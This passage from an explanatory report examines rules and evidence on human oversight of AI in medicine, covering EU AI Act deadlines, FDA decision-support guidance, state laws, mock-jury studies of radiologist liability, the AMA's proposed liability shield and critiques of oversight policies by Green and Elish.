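The EU or a member state can also exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate. That could remove the check from police work, where wrong matches have led to arrests. Another part of the Act gives some protection by forbidding police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a face search of recorded footage. Detroit's similar rule, adopted after the arrest of Robert Williams, also covers line-ups that follow directly from a match.

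### When the duties apply

The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026, a few weeks before the first of them were due to apply. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including identifying people at a distance | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
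| Products covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Medical devices are in the second group, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes. The EU's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Some systems may never have to comply. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as police forces, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares hospitals from replacing working software, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to delay redesigns, including ones that would make errors easier to catch.

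The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements for medical devices where existing product law gives equal protection. It is therefore not fully settled how much of Article 14 will apply to a hospital's imaging software in 2028.

### American rules on checking the basis of advice

The United States has no general law like Article 14. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29, explains which programs that advise clinicians are exempt from regulation as medical devices. An exempt program must meet four criteria:

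1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, and so avoid relying mainly on the software.

Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion and remains a device. The FDA counts any image as medical if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a phone photo of a rash would count.

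The fourth criterion resembles Article 14, but it is a condition for avoiding regulation. The guidance doesn't impose it on image software, which has to go through the FDA's device rules. The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by describing the data and methods behind the advice, reporting the results of validation studies and pointing out missing or unexpected inputs. Pointing out missing inputs would help with mirages if the software detected that the scan was missing.

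The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. This is sensible, and the same concern applies to regulated products such as TruDi.

The FDA can treat two very similar products differently because one analyses images and the other only text. It doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided the program meets the other conditions. If the program also analyses the scan to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it. Lotter, a researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, warns that language models used in this way could still make a wrong recommendation that the clinician doesn't catch. The clinician can compare the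 summary with the written findings, but that won't reveal anything the radiologist missed.

Some states directly require a clinician's involvement. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a doctor or another qualified professional. Neither law requires anyone to measure how often these reviewers catch an error, so the paperwork might not show whether a reviewer checks carefully or approves everything.

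### A missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer

None of these rules determines who pays when a patient is hurt. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts have set few precedents on how AI affects this, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

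Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University put the question to members of the public in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The first patient suffered irreversible brain damage and the second died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

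| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version of each case. When the AI had found it, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher than without AI in the first case and 13.5 points higher in the second. When the AI had also missed it, the difference from the version without AI could be due to chance.

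Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". Another, more reasonable explanation is that jurors may infer that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed, because a bleed that software found was probably visible on the scan. The inference is imperfect, because software can detect things that people can't and also makes lucky guesses.

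### What the error rates told jurors

The jurors who learned about the AI's errors received one of two figures. If the AI had flagged the scan, they learned that 50% of its alarms are false (its false discovery rate). If the AI had cleared the scan, they learned that 1% of the scans it clears do show the abnormality (its false omission rate).

Both figures helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The effects were smaller in the cancer case, where the 5.6-point drop after jurors learned the false discovery rate could easily be due to chance in groups of about 135 people. The researchers think any reminder that AI makes mistakes leads jurors to forgive human mistakes too. They used only one value of each rate, so they couldn't test whether jurors respond to the size of the number or just to being given a number.

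The choice of figure matters because both are easy to misread. If one in 100 scans shows a bleed, software that clears every scan misses every bleed but has a false omission rate of only 1%. Jurors may take that number as proof that the AI is excellent and conclude that a bleed it missed must have been almost invisible.

The 50% figure isn't clearly a good excuse either. It means a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist reads it. If the radiologist misses 10% of bleeds, clears 95% of scans without a bleed and errs independently of the AI, a negative reading multiplies the odds of a bleed by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, which leaves a chance of about 10%. That is high for a patient who may be about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse. The patient's lawyer could use the same error rate to argue that the radiologist should have asked a colleague for a second opinion.

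### Reading the scan twice

In a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team tested whether the order of the work affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the study used the brain bleed case with 282 new participants. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and found no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with its feedback, and found no bleed either time.

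After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but by these figures it was 41% more likely.

The second reading didn't help the patient in this story, so the participants were judging the radiologist's effort, not its result. The experiments on wrong advice didn't settle whether reading first protects real patients. The extra reading also takes time, and the study didn't test whether it helps the radiologist's defence when the AI misses the abnormality.

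All these figures come from people who read a short description. A real jury hears lawyers and expert witnesses and discusses the case before voting, and doctors win most of the malpractice cases that reach a verdict. The percentages therefore don't predict verdicts. The differences between versions of the description are better evidence, and they could matter outside court, because most cases settle and lawyers negotiate with a jury's possible decision in mind.

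### Do medical experts judge differently?

If the penalty came only from the public's exaggerated faith in AI, experts should be less likely to impose it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The study repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The 2026 study concerned treatment, not images.

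Participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, so that the two rows for each dose differ only in the AI's advice:

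| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed with the doctor | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Agreed with the doctor | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

American adults rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points lower when it went against the AI, whichever dose the patient received. German doctors rated it 0.76 points lower when the dose was nonstandard. Their smaller reduction for the standard dose could be due to chance. Medical training evidently doesn't remove the effect. But every average is above the middle of the scale, so a typical participant found even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable.

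Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would reject good but unusual AI advice for fear of being sued. These results suggest the opposite danger, that doctors will accept AI advice they think is wrong.

### Why a radiologist might order another scan

A radiologist who doubts an AI alarm can dismiss it or order another test. Dismissing a correct alarm could lead to a lawsuit in which the AI's output is evidence for the patient. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a review of AI's effects on radiologists. Ordering a test for a false alarm has little downside for the radiologist, because the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort and somebody else usually pays. Baird sees this as an incentive never to disagree with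 AI.

A simple threshold shows how this could lead to needless tests. If c is the cost of a test and h is the harm it would prevent when the abnormality is real, a test is worthwhile when the probability of an abnormality is above:

c ÷ h

As an invented example, if a missed abnormality is 50 times as bad as a needless test, testing is worthwhile when the probability of an abnormality is above 2%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem twice as bad to the radiologist, who also feels only half the harm of a needless test, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Patients whose probability is between 0.5% and 2% then get tests that do more harm than good on average. No study has yet measured how much AI alarms increase such "defensive medicine".

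The mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who agreed with an AI that had missed the abnormality, and in the brain bleed case they were more lenient once they learned how rarely the AI missed a bleed. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives radiologists a new reason to follow up the AI's alarms but no new reason to search the scans it has cleared, where missed cancers are hardest to notice.

### The American Medical Association's liability shield

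In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA wants to hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and publish data on their products' performance and limits.

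The AMA's best argument is about errors doctors can't detect. An AI system could give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check the data it used. A hospital that requires the system, or a company that can test and correct it, is better able to prevent such an error. But if neither has to pay for the harm, they have little financial reason to prevent it.

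One argument against a liability shield is that it weakens the reviewer's reason to check. A radiologist who can't be sued for approving an AI's mistake may still care about patients, but has less to lose by approving quickly on a busy day. The AMA itself insists that doctors remain central to patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). If a doctor's judgment is an essential safeguard, it is hard to argue that the doctor shouldn't answer for failing to use it.

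A liability shield for doctors could also leave patients with nobody to sue. In an Alabama case over a death after heart screening, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state protected doctors but kept enforcing such licences, both doctors and developers could avoid paying. The AMA's proposals on insurance and vendor responsibility are meant to prevent this, so a legislature that adopted only the shield would leave patients without that protection.

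The words "as intended" may limit doctors' legal protection more than they expect. If a product's instructions require the radiologist to examine every image, one who approves its reports without looking at the images hasn't used it as intended. Lawmakers could make this explicit by protecting doctors only if they recorded their own reading first, or if they couldn't have detected the error.

The shield, as reported, covers injuries caused by AI products, so it also wouldn't help the radiologists in the mock trials who overruled a correct AI.

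### Green's and Elish's objections to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make things worse. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the promise of oversight still makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because officials can answer any concern about errors by pointing to the person overseeing the tool.

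Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the plan and reject it. Article 14 requires less, since a provider can comply by equipping people to oversee a system without showing that they catch its errors.

Human review does work in some settings, such as PRAIM's safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Green's proposal can accommodate such results, because they are the kind of evidence it requires. The harder problem for the proposal is that large trials take years, and a strict requirement for evidence could keep a useful tool from patients who have no specialist. It may be reasonable to ask for a small experiment with planted errors before a tool goes into use and for random audits afterwards.

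In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the blame lands on the nearest person, who may have had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

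In a *JAMA Health Forum* article that Bettelheim quotes, Johns Hopkins University researchers write that in medicine, too, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They note that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

The mock-jury studies offer only limited support for this view. Participants could choose whether to blame the radiologist but had no option to blame the company that made the software, so the studies can't show blame moving from one to the other. Compared with cases where there was no AI, participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI was right, but not when it had made the same mistake as the radiologist.

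Some operators also deserve the blame they get. The New York detectives who arrested Trevis Williams had a description he clearly didn't fit, and they could have checked his phone's location first. A surgeon who trusts a misplaced icon on a screen and has no quick way to check it is much more like the pilots in Elish's example.
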